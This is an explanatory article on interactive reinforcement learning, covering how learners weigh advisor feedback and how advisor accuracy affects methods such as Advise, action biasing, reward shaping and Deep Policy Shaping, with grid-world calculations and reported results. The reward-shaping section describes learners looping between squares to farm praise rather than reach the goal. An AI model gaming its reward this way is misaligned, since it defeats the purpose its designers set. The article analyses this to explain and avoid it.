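# Modelling advisor accuracy and consistency in interactive reinforcement learning

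## Learning from reward and from an advisor

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward. Interactive reinforcement learning adds an advisor, which may be a person, a sensor or another program. The advisor comments on the learner's actions or suggests the next one. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, trace this idea to a remark by Alan Turing in 1950 and to the "Advice Taker" that John McCarthy described in 1959. They also repeat an outline from the early 1980s that splits advice-taking into five steps: getting the advice, giving it an internal form, making it usable, merging it with what the program already has, and judging its value. The fifth step is necessary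 because real advisors make mistakes, and without an estimate of how often they do, there is no sound way to set how much their advice should count.

### A grid world

In a simple example, a robot starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and has to reach a goal in the top right corner. Grid worlds like this are a classic testbed because experiments on them run fast and participants need no special knowledge (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021, *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*). Every move earns the robot a reward of −1, even if it bumps into a wall, except the move into the goal, which earns 1 and ends the run.

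Each square is a state, and the four moves (up, down, left, right) are the actions. A policy gives, for every state, the probability of taking each action. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Let it be 0.9 on this board.

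A Q-value, written Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Suppose the robot is on the top middle square, next to the goal, and will act optimally after its next move. Moving right has a Q-value of 1. Moving left or down puts the robot two moves from the goal and has a Q-value of −1.09. Moving up wastes one move by bumping into the wall and has a Q-value of −0.1. Once a learner has these values, it can choose well by taking the action with the highest one.

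At the start it does not have them. Q-learning, a standard method for finding them, begins with arbitrary values and corrects one after every move:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s′ is the square where the robot lands, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The bracket is the gap between what the move turned out to be worth and what the learner expected, and the learning rate α sets the fraction of that gap to close. With all values at 0 and α at 0.5, the first move from the top middle square into the goal raises its Q-value to 0.5, the second to 0.75 and the third to 0.875. Until the first of those moves, the top middle square has no value to pass back to the top left square. Value spreads backwards from the goal by roughly one square per visit.

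Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that a table of values updated this way converges to the optimal values, so long as the learner keeps trying every action in every state. Learners usually meet that condition by sometimes acting at random. Under the ε-greedy rule, they take a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise take the action that looks best. The proof guarantees eventual convergence, but learning can be very slow. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, note that learners can need millions of samples even for Atari games that people find simple. The main reason for bringing in an advisor is to reduce the number of samples needed.

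### What an advisor says, and when

An advisor can give evaluative feedback, which judges a move after it is made, usually as "right" or "wrong", or action advice, which names a move beforehand, such as "go right". Najar and Chetouani similarly distinguish guidance, which concerns future moves, from feedback, which concerns past ones. Corrective feedback has features of both, since it arrives after the move but names the move the robot should have made. In a pairwise preference, the advisor compares two stretches of behaviour, say a four-move route to the goal and a six-move one, and picks the better without judging any single step. Developers train language models on comparisons of this kind.

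The forms differ in how much information they give the learner. Suppose the advisor is accurate, only one of the four moves is best, and the learner has no idea which. Action advice identifies the best move, which provides two bits of information. A label on a randomly chosen move provides about 0.8 bits on average. A "right" label also identifies the best move, but three times out of four the label is "wrong" and rules out only one move. A preference between two routes provides at most one bit and does not show which step made the difference.

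Random guessing also gives different accuracies for the two kinds of advice. An advisor who labels moves right or wrong by tossing a coin is correct half the time, while one who names a move at random is correct only a quarter of the time on a square with a single best move, such as the top middle one. An accuracy of 50% is therefore worthless for right-or-wrong labels but quite useful for named moves.

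Najar and Chetouani report that when people can only signal "right" or "wrong", they use these signals to guide the learner's next action as well as to evaluate its last one. A learner that treats every signal as an evaluation will count some of the guidance as error.

### Where the feedback goes

The learner can keep a table H(s,a) of the feedback on each move, positive for praise and negative for criticism, and a weight β that sets how much that feedback counts.

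Reward shaping adds the feedback to the reward, so the learner optimises R(s,a) + βH(s,a). The learner may then gain more by repeating a praised move than by reaching the goal. Suppose the advisor comments only occasionally and has praised one move, the step from the top left square to the top middle, and that this praise adds 3 to the reward each time the robot repeats the step. The robot can then keep moving between the two squares, gaining 2 on the way out and losing 1 on the way back. The discounted return from the top left square is about 5.8 for moving back and forth and 2.9 for going on to the goal. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), found this fault in small versions of two video games. Their Frogger learner fell into endless loops whenever praise was worth more than 1 point, and their Pac-Man oscillated between adjacent cells until the ghost came near.

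A known condition rules out such loops. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) restates it as requiring that the bonus for moving from s to s′ have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a fixed score for each state. Shaping then preserves the optimal policy. These terms cancel along any path, so going round in circles earns nothing extra. Griffith and colleagues point out that infrequent or occasionally mistaken human feedback breaks the condition.

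Action biasing uses the advisor's feedback only to choose actions. The learner adds the weighted feedback to its action scores, takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + βH(s,a), and updates Q from the environment's reward alone. A wrong label can therefore make the robot choose a bad action, but it does not distort the Q-value learned for that action.

In control sharing, with probability β (capped at 1), the robot takes the action that the feedback favours, and otherwise it follows its own policy. The method never combines information from the feedback and the policy, which Griffith and colleagues consider a weakness.

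Policy shaping treats a label as evidence about which action is best. The learner turns the labels into a probability for each action, does the same with its own experience, and multiplies the two probabilities. Griffith and colleagues' Advise algorithm works this way, weighting each label according to how often the advisor is assumed to be correct.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, compared four ways of adding human feedback to a reinforcement learner: reward shaping, action biasing, control sharing and a hybrid that adds feedback to both the choice of action and the value update. They used two standard control problems, driving a weak car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart. Action biasing and control sharing did best on both, while reward shaping, even at its best setting, made no significant difference on the pole task. Knox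 and Stone concluded that feedback helps more when it acts more directly on the choice of action, and does more harm when it interferes more with the value update. Two small tasks, with feedback models from two trainers on one and from an author on the other, are weak evidence for a general rule, but their explanation is convincing. Someone who calls a move "right" has already considered its later consequences, so the label resembles a Q-value more than a reward, and a method that treats it as a reward counts those consequences twice.

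The term "policy shaping" has several meanings in the literature. Poole and Lee count action biasing and control sharing as policy shaping. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi use the term only for action advice and classify right-or-wrong labels as guided exploration. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) uses it both for the whole family of methods and for one member of that family. Griffith's narrower sense, which treats feedback as evidence about the best action, is the most useful for questions of reliability because one can estimate how strong the evidence is.

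### Three meanings of "consistency"

Papers use "consistency" and "reliability" for at least three different quantities, and a learner that measures one of them may know nothing about another.

Griffith and colleagues define consistency, C, as the probability that a label matches what the optimal policy implies about the move. They pair it with a feedback likelihood, L, the probability that the advisor gives any feedback after an action. In their model the advisor knows the right answer, but noise on the way to the learner sometimes reverses it, at the same rate for good moves and bad ones. Without this equal error rate, an advisor could be accurate but uninformative. On a board where three moves in four are bad, an advisor who answers "wrong" to everything will be correct about 75% of the time while the robot moves at random, but the answers won't help the robot distinguish good moves from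 bad ones. A footnote in the paper also separates C from confidence, which is how sure the advisor or the learner is that a label is correct.

Consistency can also mean giving the same feedback whenever the learner takes the same action in the same state. People often fail to do this, for understandable reasons. According to Poole and Lee, human input tends to change over time and depend on the learner's current policy, so a trainer may praise a clumsy step when the learner is a beginner but not later. They report that TAMER, a well-known method that learns a model of the trainer's feedback, generalises poorly when feedback varies across similar states.

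The third meaning is agreement between advisors, which needs at least two of them and no knowledge of the task.

Suppose an advisor knows the board perfectly, but an engineer has wired the advisor's two buttons the wrong way round. Every good move produces "wrong" and every bad move produces "right". The advisor always gives the same feedback on the same move, yet C is 0. A second advisor with the same faulty wiring would always agree with the first.

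This case is not unusual. If errors are independent, two labels on the same move match with probability C² + (1−C)², which stays the same if C and 1−C are swapped.

| Advisor | C | Probability that two labels on the same move match |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong one time in five | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong four times in five | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Buttons reversed | 0 | 1 |

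The last column also gives how often two separate advisors with the same C agree, again if their errors are independent. Repetition and agreement can show that an advisor performs far from chance, but not whether it is more often right or wrong. Determining that requires either evidence about the right action that does not come from the advisor or a prior assumption that advisors are more often right than wrong.

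Methods that filter feedback by confidence have the same problem. *FRESH* (2020) trains a neural network to predict the human operator's feedback and adds a bonus of 1 only when the network is confident and the robot takes the action the network predicts to be best. This filter should screen out an operator who keeps changing their mind, but it would let the reversed buttons through, because consistently reversed feedback is easy to predict. *FRESH* also keeps the environment's own reward in the sum, which provides an independent check on the operator, so the operator's mistakes need not limit the final performance.

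### Too much trust and too little

In action biasing and control sharing, β sets how much the learner trusts its advisor. In Advise, the assumed consistency Ĉ does this; it is the value the learner uses for C without knowing the true one. If either parameter is too high, the learner copies the advisor's errors, and it can also miss the experience that would expose them. For example, suppose the robot is back on the top middle square with the reversed buttons, and a "wrong" label subtracts 100 from a move's score. Moving right, into the goal, now has a very low score. Under an ε-greedy rule with ε at 0.1, the robot will still try it by chance about once in forty visits. Each try earns the reward, but the move's Q-value can never rise above 1, which is too small to offset the penalty of 100, so the learner's behaviour does not change.

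One remedy, used by Knox and Stone, is to gradually reduce the influence of feedback in parts of the task that have had no recent training, so that the learner eventually relies on reward alone. This limits the damage from a bad advisor, but it discounts a good advisor just as fast, because the schedule depends on the time since the last label and ignores the quality of the labels.

Trusting the advisor too little is safer than trusting it too much, but it still slows learning. Griffith and colleagues found that with Ĉ at 0.55 and a true C of 0.8, Advise learned about as slowly as a learner with no advisor. On the small board, a robot that believed the advisor's "right" on the move into the goal would have learned that move on the first visit. Without that feedback, the robot has to find the goal by wandering, then wait for the value of reaching it to spread back across the squares.

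## How Advise turns right-or-wrong labels into a policy

Advise counts how often the advisor has labelled each move from each square "right" and how often "wrong". It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the move is optimal, comparing how likely those labels would be if the move were optimal with how likely they would be if it were not. The formulas below use C in place of Ĉ, as if the learner knew the true value.

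### Evidence about one move

Suppose the robot is on the bottom right square of the three-by-three board, two squares below the goal. Moving up is the only optimal move there. The advisor has labelled that move "right" u times and "wrong" v times.

If moving up is optimal, each label comes out "right" with probability C, and the labels together have probability C^u · (1−C)^v. If it is not optimal, they have probability (1−C)^u · C^v. Griffith and colleagues start with equal odds on the two possibilities, so the probability that the move is optimal is the first expression divided by the sum of both. Dividing top and bottom by C^v · (1−C)^v leaves a formula that depends only on the difference Δ = u − v:

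P(optimal) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.8 that the action is right, two give 0.94 and three give 0.985. A "wrong" label cancels a "right" one, so ten of each leave the probability at 0.5, where it began. An advisor with a C of 0.8 would produce such an even split only about once in 500 sets of twenty labels. The split is therefore good evidence that C is lower than 0.8, but the formula uses a fixed C, so the split does not change it.

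### One best move per square

If exactly one move is optimal, a label on any move is also evidence about the others. The hypothesis that up is best predicts mostly "right" labels on up and mostly "wrong" labels elsewhere. Multiplying the probabilities of all the labels in the square, and cancelling as before, gives the feedback policy π_F:

π_F(s,a) ∝ C^Δ(s,a) · (1−C)^(sum of the other actions' Δ)

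This simplifies further. Dividing every action's score by (1−C) raised to the sum of all the Δ values in the square changes nothing after normalisation, because the divisor is the same for each action. What remains is

π_F(s,a) ∝ (C/(1−C))^Δ(s,a)

Each "right" label therefore multiplies a move's odds against any other move by C/(1−C), and each "wrong" label divides them by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, each label adds or subtracts ln(C/(1−C)), the log-odds weight. This weight is 1.39 when C is 0.8 and 0.20 when C is 0.55, so one label from the first advisor counts as much as about seven from the second.

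Now suppose the advisor has twice called the move up "right", has once called the move down "wrong", and has not commented on the other two. In the order up, left, down, right, Δ is (2, 0, −1, 0). With C at 0.8 the factor is 4, and the scores are 16, 1, 0.25 and 1. Dividing by their sum gives

π_F = (0.877, 0.055, 0.014, 0.055)

Three labels have taken the learner from no preference to near certainty, and much of that shift comes from assuming that only one move is best. If any number of moves could be optimal, the learner would apply the one-move formula to each separately and get 0.94, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.50. Rescaled to sum to 1, these values give the favoured move a probability of only 0.44. Griffith and colleagues defended the assumption to their reviewers by arguing that a yes to one move is also a no to the rest, so the learner gets more information from each label.

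### Multiplying by the learner's own policy

The learner also has a policy π_R from its own experience of reward. Advise multiplies the two, action by action, and rescales the result:

π ∝ π_R × π_F

Suppose the robot has not yet found the goal from this square. Every move has given it a reward of −1, and the moves it has tried most look worst, so π_R is (0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2). Multiplying by π_F and rescaling gives about (0.70, 0.18, 0.03, 0.09), so the robot now favours the first move, which was the least likely based on its own experience alone.

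With C at 0.55, the same labels give a feedback policy of about (0.35, 0.23, 0.19, 0.23) and a combined policy of about (0.15, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20). The robot is still most likely to go left, and the labels raise the chance of the correct move by only five percentage points.

In logarithms, the rule adds Δ · ln(C/(1−C)) to ln π_R. This looks much like action biasing, which adds weighted feedback to the Q-values, but in Advise Δ never enters the Q-values, and the log-odds weight has no units of reward. If a designer multiplied every reward in the game by 100, the weight β in action biasing would need to change, but C would not. One reviewer argued that Δ is itself just a value. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) goes further and misleadingly lists Advise among the methods that use feedback as reward.

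The justification for multiplying is again Bayes' rule. Griffith and colleagues cite Bailer-Jones and Smith (2011), in *Combining probabilities*, a technical note on problems such as telling stars from quasars with two kinds of measurement. Applied to the robot, its result is

P(a is best | rewards, labels) ∝ P(a is best | rewards) × P(a is best | labels) / P(a is best)

The last term is the probability before any evidence. If it is the same for every action, it cancels, leaving the product rule.

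The formula requires the rewards and the labels to be independent once the best move is fixed. Two good sources will still usually agree, but they must not share errors. A person who labels moves by watching the robot's running score would violate this condition, because both policies would then depend on the same rewards, and multiplying the policies would count those rewards twice.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out what such mistakes do to yes-or-no questions. Starting from even odds, two independent reports of 0.8 combine to 0.94. If both reports repeat the same evidence, the right answer is still 0.8. Multiplication also counts a shared prior twice, which gives the wrong answer if that prior is uneven. Advise avoids double-counting the prior because π_F starts from equal odds on every action, so any initial preference in π_R counts only once.

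### Where the learner's own policy comes from

Tammet and colleagues also require the reports to be calibrated, so events given a probability of 0.8 should happen 80% of the time. Ordinary Q-learning cannot supply a calibrated π_R because it stores one number for each move and no measure of uncertainty. Griffith and colleagues therefore used a method from *Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998).

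Bayesian Q-learning treats the return from each move as normally distributed, with an unknown mean and spread. For each move, it stores four numbers that describe its current beliefs about that mean and spread. To get π_R, the learner draws one possible Q-value for each move from these beliefs, notes which move has the highest value, and repeats this many times. A π_R of 0.1 for going up means that going up had the highest value in about a tenth of the draws.

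These probabilities can be badly overconfident. After a move, the learner has seen only one reward, so it estimates the rest of the return from its beliefs about the next square. The simpler of Dearden and colleagues' two update rules treats the result as a full observation of the return, even when those beliefs are little more than a guess. The learner then becomes confident in its estimate of the mean return too quickly and can settle on a poor move. The other rule is more cautious but needs numerical integration.

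Griffith and colleagues reported that their learner converged too quickly. They kept the product rule and added an exploration parameter, which they tuned by hand to 0.5 for Pac-Man and 0.0001 for Frogger. Advise has only one parameter for feedback, as they claim, but the exploration parameter also affects the balance between feedback and experience.

Reviewers also objected that multiplication gives both sources equal weight even when one is less reliable. The rebuttal was that each distribution already expresses its own uncertainty, so when C is near 0.5, π_F is nearly flat and the product is nearly π_R. This is correct if both distributions are calibrated, but an overconfident π_R can outweigh good advice before the learner has enough experience to justify it.

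A π_R that can never become confident causes the opposite problem. *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one good and one bad action, and an advisor whose policy puts 0.99 on the bad one. An ε-greedy learner that has fully learned the task still gives the bad action a small probability, and multiplying the two policies magnifies it. If the learner gives the bad action a probability of 0.001, the combined policy picks it about 9% of the time, rising to about 92% if the learner gives it 0.1. More experience doesn't help, because ε keeps the learner's probability for the bad action from falling any further. With Bayesian Q-learning, that probability can keep shrinking as evidence accumulates.

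The probability that an action is best also doesn't reflect how much better it is than the alternatives. Dearden and colleagues point out that their sampling method explores in the same way whether the second action might be slightly better or enormously better. Advise has this limitation in both factors of its product, since a "wrong" label counts the same for a wasted step as for a step in front of a car.

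### What different values of C do

The table applies five values of C to the same labels and the same π_R.

| C | Factor per "right" label | Log-odds weight | Up | Left | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
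| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When C is 0.5, the labels have no effect and the robot follows its own policy. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so praise counts against a move and criticism counts for it. An advisor with reversed buttons is very useful if the learner knows about the reversal. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) reports simulations on a small Pac-Man board in which the learner estimated C as it trained. Results were better the further C was from 0.5, in either direction.

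Griffith and colleagues argue that for any C other than 0.5, the labels alone will eventually identify the optimal policy, so long as the advisor keeps giving them. The time this takes varies greatly with C. At a C of 0.55, each label carries a seventh of the weight it has at 0.8, and labels cancel one another far more often, so the average net gain per label is about 40 times smaller.

As C approaches 1, the weight grows without limit. At exactly 1, a single "right" label gives every other move a probability of zero, and no amount of reward can raise it. Two "right" labels on different moves would make every hypothesis impossible and leave the formula undefined. Griffith and colleagues therefore require C to lie strictly between 0 and 1.

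Absolute trust in bad advice also affects what the learner does outside the state where the advice applies. Plisnier and colleagues describe a task with two states. In the first, the learner can take a reward of 1 and stop, or move on to the second, where one action earns 10 and the other loses 10. Mistaken advice forces it to take the losing action there. Q-learning still values the second state at 10, because its update assumes that the learner will choose the best action next, so the learner keeps moving to the second state and losing 10. Methods that learn from the actions actually taken learn that the second state leads to a loss, so they take the reward of 1.

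### Where the assumptions fail

If the advisor knows the right answer and only the channel is noisy, each new label on a move is independent evidence. But a real person may be wrong about the move itself and give the same wrong label every time. If an advisor is wrong about one move in five and never changes a label, C is 0.8 averaged over moves. Ten "right" labels on the same move are then worth no more than one and justify odds of 4 to 1, but the one-move formula gives odds of about a million to one. Treating repeated labels as independent is probably the most damaging of the simplifications, because when the advisor is wrong about a move, extra feedback makes the learner more certain of the error instead of correcting it.

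Advise also assumes that errors are equally likely everywhere. Suppose an advisor is perfect on half the board but has a C of 0.6 on the other half, where the view is poor. If C is set to the average, again 0.8, each label on the poor half counts for more than three times what it should, and each label on the good half counts for too little.

The error rate can also change as trainers raise their standards. In an example from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), the trainer praises the second-best of three actions while the learner usually picks the worst, but criticizes it once the learner usually picks the best. Advise adds up these labels, so the early praise still counts until later criticism cancels it.

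A reviewer of the Advise paper raised a similar case from animal training. To teach a rat to pull a chain, a trainer first rewards the rat for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues answered that such feedback would guide exploration, and that the policy learned from reward would take over once the feedback stopped. But Δ does not fade, so five early "right" labels, with C at 0.8, leave a move favoured by 1,024 to 1 over one with no labels. The policy learned from reward must favour the unlabelled move by more than 1,024 to 1 before the learner becomes more likely to choose it.

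The assumption of one optimal move is false on half of the squares in the grid world. From the centre, for example, going up and going right are equally good. This usually does little harm. If the advisor praises both moves, both become more likely to be chosen over the bad ones, and if the learner becomes certain of one of them, it has still chosen an optimal move. The larger difficulty is in defining C, because it is unclear whether praise for the other good move should count as an error. Griffith and colleagues avoided this question in their experiments by subtracting 10 points from the reward for any extra optimal action, so their results do not show how Advise handles ties.

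Finally, Advise treats every label as a comment on the last action. If the robot goes up and then left before a slow advisor labels the move up as right, Advise credits the move left instead. These errors fall repeatedly on whichever moves tend to follow good ones, so averaging over many labels does not remove them. Griffith and colleagues left this problem for future work. Advise also ignores silence, which wastes information if the advisor speaks up only when something is wrong.

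### Deep Policy Shaping

A table of Δ values works only if the learner returns to the same states. A robot arm's joint angles vary continuously, so it almost never returns to exactly the same state, and nearly every state it enters has no labels. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replace the table with a neural network that generalises from labelled states to similar ones. They call this Deep Policy Shaping.

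The network takes a state as input and produces, for each action, a probability y that the action is optimal. Whether the action is truly optimal is a latent variable, meaning one that affects the data but that the learner never observes. The learner sees only a label, which matches the truth with probability C. The network therefore gives a "right" label the probability

P("right") = yC + (1−y)(1−C)

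and a "wrong" label the remaining probability. Training adjusts the network to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each label the advisor actually produced.

When C is 1, this is the standard loss for training a yes-or-no classifier. When C is 0, it is the same loss with the labels reversed, and at 0.5 the label has no effect on training. Other values between 0 and 1 limit how much any one label can affect training. Suppose C is 0.8 and the network assigns a 99% probability to an action being bad when a "right" label arrives. The standard loss would be 4.6, which would push the network's estimate strongly towards the new label. The modified loss is 1.6, close to its maximum, because a C of 0.8 means that a fifth of all labels are expected to be wrong.

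Wei and colleagues note that their model of the labels leads to the original formula when states are discrete, but training does not reproduce it because the loss scores each label separately. With C at 0.8 and 70% of an action's labels "right", a network free to fit each state exactly would settle on a y of about 0.83, whether it had seen ten labels or a hundred. Advise would put the odds at 256 to 1 after ten labels, and higher with more labels in the same proportion. Wei and colleagues partly compensate by giving the network several sets of outputs on a shared base, since such ensembles tend to represent uncertainty better.

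They then multiply the network's probabilities by the policy of a deep Q-network, a standard learner that uses a neural network to estimate Q-values. That policy gives higher probability to actions with higher Q-values, but its probabilities are not estimates of which action is best, so the Bayesian case for multiplying is weaker than in Advise. The first network also allows several actions to be optimal, so praise can at most double an action's factor, from 0.5 (no information) to 1 (certainly optimal), while criticism can reduce it to 0 (certainly wrong).

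Wei and colleagues guard against overfitting to wrong labels by forcing the network's outputs into a band around 0.5 that narrows over time. At the settings they tried, the band's width halves every 23,000 to 230,000 steps. Like Knox and Stone's fading schedule, the band does not depend on how good the labels are.

The experimenters tested the method on a simulated two-jointed arm that earns a reward only when its tip is very close to a target. A previously trained network served as the advisor. It labelled one action every ten steps for the first 10,000 steps, or about 1,000 labels, and the experimenters flipped none, 25% or 40% of them at random. They compared the method with the deep Q-network alone and with DQN-TAMER, which combines Q-values with a learned prediction of the feedback but has no parameter for the advisor's accuracy. The table shows the change in total reward over training,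 measured as the area under the learning curve, relative to the deep Q-network alone.

| Correct labels | Deep Policy Shaping, best settings | DQN-TAMER, best settings | Deep Policy Shaping, average settings | DQN-TAMER, average settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +35% | +25% | +16% | +5% |
| 75% | +15% | +1% | +4% | +1% |
| 60% | +6% | +11% | −2% | −6% |

The results for the best settings come from the best of ten random choices, with ten runs each. The averages cover 100 random choices with one run each and are more useful, since few people could collect human feedback ten times to tune a system. On average settings, the gain from Deep Policy Shaping was statistically significant only when every label was correct. When 60% of labels were correct, its small loss was not significant, while DQN-TAMER did significantly worse than having no advisor. Modelling the errors seems to have done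 more to protect the learner from bad advice than to help it benefit from the advice.

The results for the best settings are noisier. DQN-TAMER apparently gained more from labels that were 60% correct than from those that were 75% correct, which is hard to explain except by chance. With 75% correct labels, Deep Policy Shaping's 14% advantage over DQN-TAMER was significant in a direct comparison, but the overall test across the three methods narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054).

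The experiment also favoured Deep Policy Shaping, because the errors were independent and equally likely everywhere, as its model assumes, and the experimenters gave it the exact value of C. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated advisor only approximates a person, and they leave tests with human feedback to future work.

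## How performance falls as the advisor's accuracy falls

To measure the effect of a bad advisor, experimenters usually program an advisor with the right answers, make it err at a chosen rate, and compare the learner's reward with and without its advice. Griffith and colleagues did this for Advise, action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping, running all four on the same Bayesian Q-learner.

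### Four methods in two small games

Griffith and colleagues' Pac-Man board was a 5×5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost. The learner earned 500 points for clearing the board and 10 for each pellet, with 1 point deducted for every time step and 500 for losing to the ghost. Frogger was a 4×4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. The learner earned 500 points for crossing the road and lost 500 for hitting a car or the water. A person marked the best action in every state by hand, and the simulated advisor judged the learner's moves against those marks. Griffith and colleagues varied how often the advisor commented (L) and how often it was correct (C), and their learning curves average 500 runs of 300 episodes each.

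In the table, 0 means no better than the learner alone, and 1 appears to mean the highest reward the game allows.

| Advisor | Game | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Infrequent (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| | Frogger | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
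| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| | Frogger | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Inconsistent (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 | −0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The published table has a mistake in its headings. It lists L = 0.1 and C = 1.0 under "Reduced Consistency", and L = 1.0 and C = 0.55 under "Reduced Frequency". The paper's text reverses these pairings and describes the column containing −2.87 as the most extreme case of reduced consistency, so that column almost certainly belongs to C = 0.55. The scores also support this, because control sharing could hardly have lost so much if every label had been correct.

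At a C of 0.55, none of the four methods helped in Pac-Man. Advise did about as well as a learner with no advisor. Reward shaping and action biasing did worse than that, but their scores varied too much between runs to say which did more harm. Control sharing clearly failed. If the scale is as described, it lost almost three times as much reward as a perfect player could have gained.

The comparison favoured Advise because Griffith and colleagues gave it the true C in each case, but tuned the other methods for a perfect advisor and kept those settings when the advisor got worse. They acknowledged that different settings might have worked better.

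### Why the other methods fail

In action biasing, the designer must choose how many points a label is worth. Griffith and colleagues chose 100 for both games because it worked well with a perfect advisor. A food pellet in Pac-Man is worth 10, so one mistaken label could count for as much as ten pellets. When they later tried other values in Pac-Man, action biasing with labels worth 1,000 points beat the unaided learner when C was 0.8 but did far worse than it when C was 0.55, where the best value was zero. The right number of points depends on C, but action biasing includes no estimate of C.

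In control sharing, the learner follows the feedback with probability β, an influence parameter that does not depend on the number of points. β rises by 1 with each label on a move and otherwise falls by 0.001 per time step, so a single label is enough to give the feedback complete control. At a C of 0.55, an average of 55 in every 100 labels are correct, a surplus of only 10 over the wrong ones. It takes about 400 labels on a move for the expected surplus to reach twice its standard deviation. Until then, the learner is often following feedback that is little better than chance, in a game where one bad step can lose 500 points.

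Because reward shaping has the loop problem described earlier, Griffith and colleagues had to make each label worth only 1 point in Frogger. That is tiny beside a prize of 500, which probably explains why the method had so little effect there. The loops did less harm in Pac-Man, so the researchers could keep the value at 100. With C at 0.55, a good move in Pac-Man earns an average bonus of 10 and a bad move an average penalty of 10, but each label adds or subtracts 100. This noise, ten times the size of the signal, enters the Q-values and spreads to other states.

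A designer can prevent lasting damage by restricting the form of the bonus. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses the loop-free form of shaping from the first section, and a language model scores each state between 0 and 1 for progress towards a subgoal. Poor scores can slow learning but cannot change which policy is optimal. The guarantee does not limit how long learning takes, and it applies to scores for states, not to right-or-wrong labels on moves.

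Action biasing clearly beat Advise in one case, Pac-Man with the moderate advisor, by 0.25 to 0.13. Griffith and colleagues suggest that labels arrived often enough to offset action biasing's excessive trust in them, so its stronger influence moved the learner towards the goal without trapping it in loops. Advise does not use how often labels arrive. The advantage did not carry over to Frogger, another small game, where Advise won by 0.22 to 0.09 with the same advisor.

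### A larger board

The influence parameter also has to suit the size of the game. If a label's influence falls by 0.001 per step, it disappears after 1,000 steps. On a 4×4 board the learner will probably have returned to the same state many times by then, but on a larger board it may not have returned at all.

Griffith and colleagues tested this by enlarging Frogger to a 6×6 grid with four cars. They built the advisor by running Bayesian Q-learning 500 times for 50,000 episodes and recording the best action in each of the 33,360 states it found. They set L to 0.5 and C to 0.8, as in the moderate case, and averaged 160 learning curves for each method. Advise still learned faster than the unaided learner, while the other three methods made almost no difference.

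A designer could probably restore the other methods' benefit by making the influence of advice fade more slowly, but would have to find new settings for each task. C needs no such adjustment because it describes the advisor, not the board. The experiment used a fairly good advisor, so it is evidence that the other methods waste good advice in larger tasks, but it does not test whether bad advice does more damage there.

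### More advice or better advice

In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) varied the accuracy and frequency of advice separately. Their simulated robot has to wipe both halves of a table with a sponge, moving a cup out of the way. The task has 53 states and seven actions. The reward is 1 for finishing, −1 for a fatal mistake, such as trying to pick up the cup while holding the sponge, and −0.01 for every other step. A fatal mistake also ends the episode. The advisor, a program that has already learned the task by itself, recommends the next action.

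Learners advised on about a quarter of moves did no better than unaided ones when C was 0.8, but nearly as well as those given correct advice on every move when C was 0.95. More frequent advice made little difference at any accuracy, and slightly reduced the reward when C was 0.75.

The learner carries out advice without weighing it against its own experience, so wrong advice can do harm even when the advisor's accuracy is 0.75, far better than the one in seven expected from guessing. Under the rules of the simulation, the quickest way to clean the table takes about 13 moves. If each move has a one-in-four chance of coming with advice, the robot will receive at least one wrong instruction in 57% of such episodes when C is 0.75, but in only 15% when C is 0.95. Some of these mistakes waste a step and others end the episode, and more frequent advice leads to more of them.

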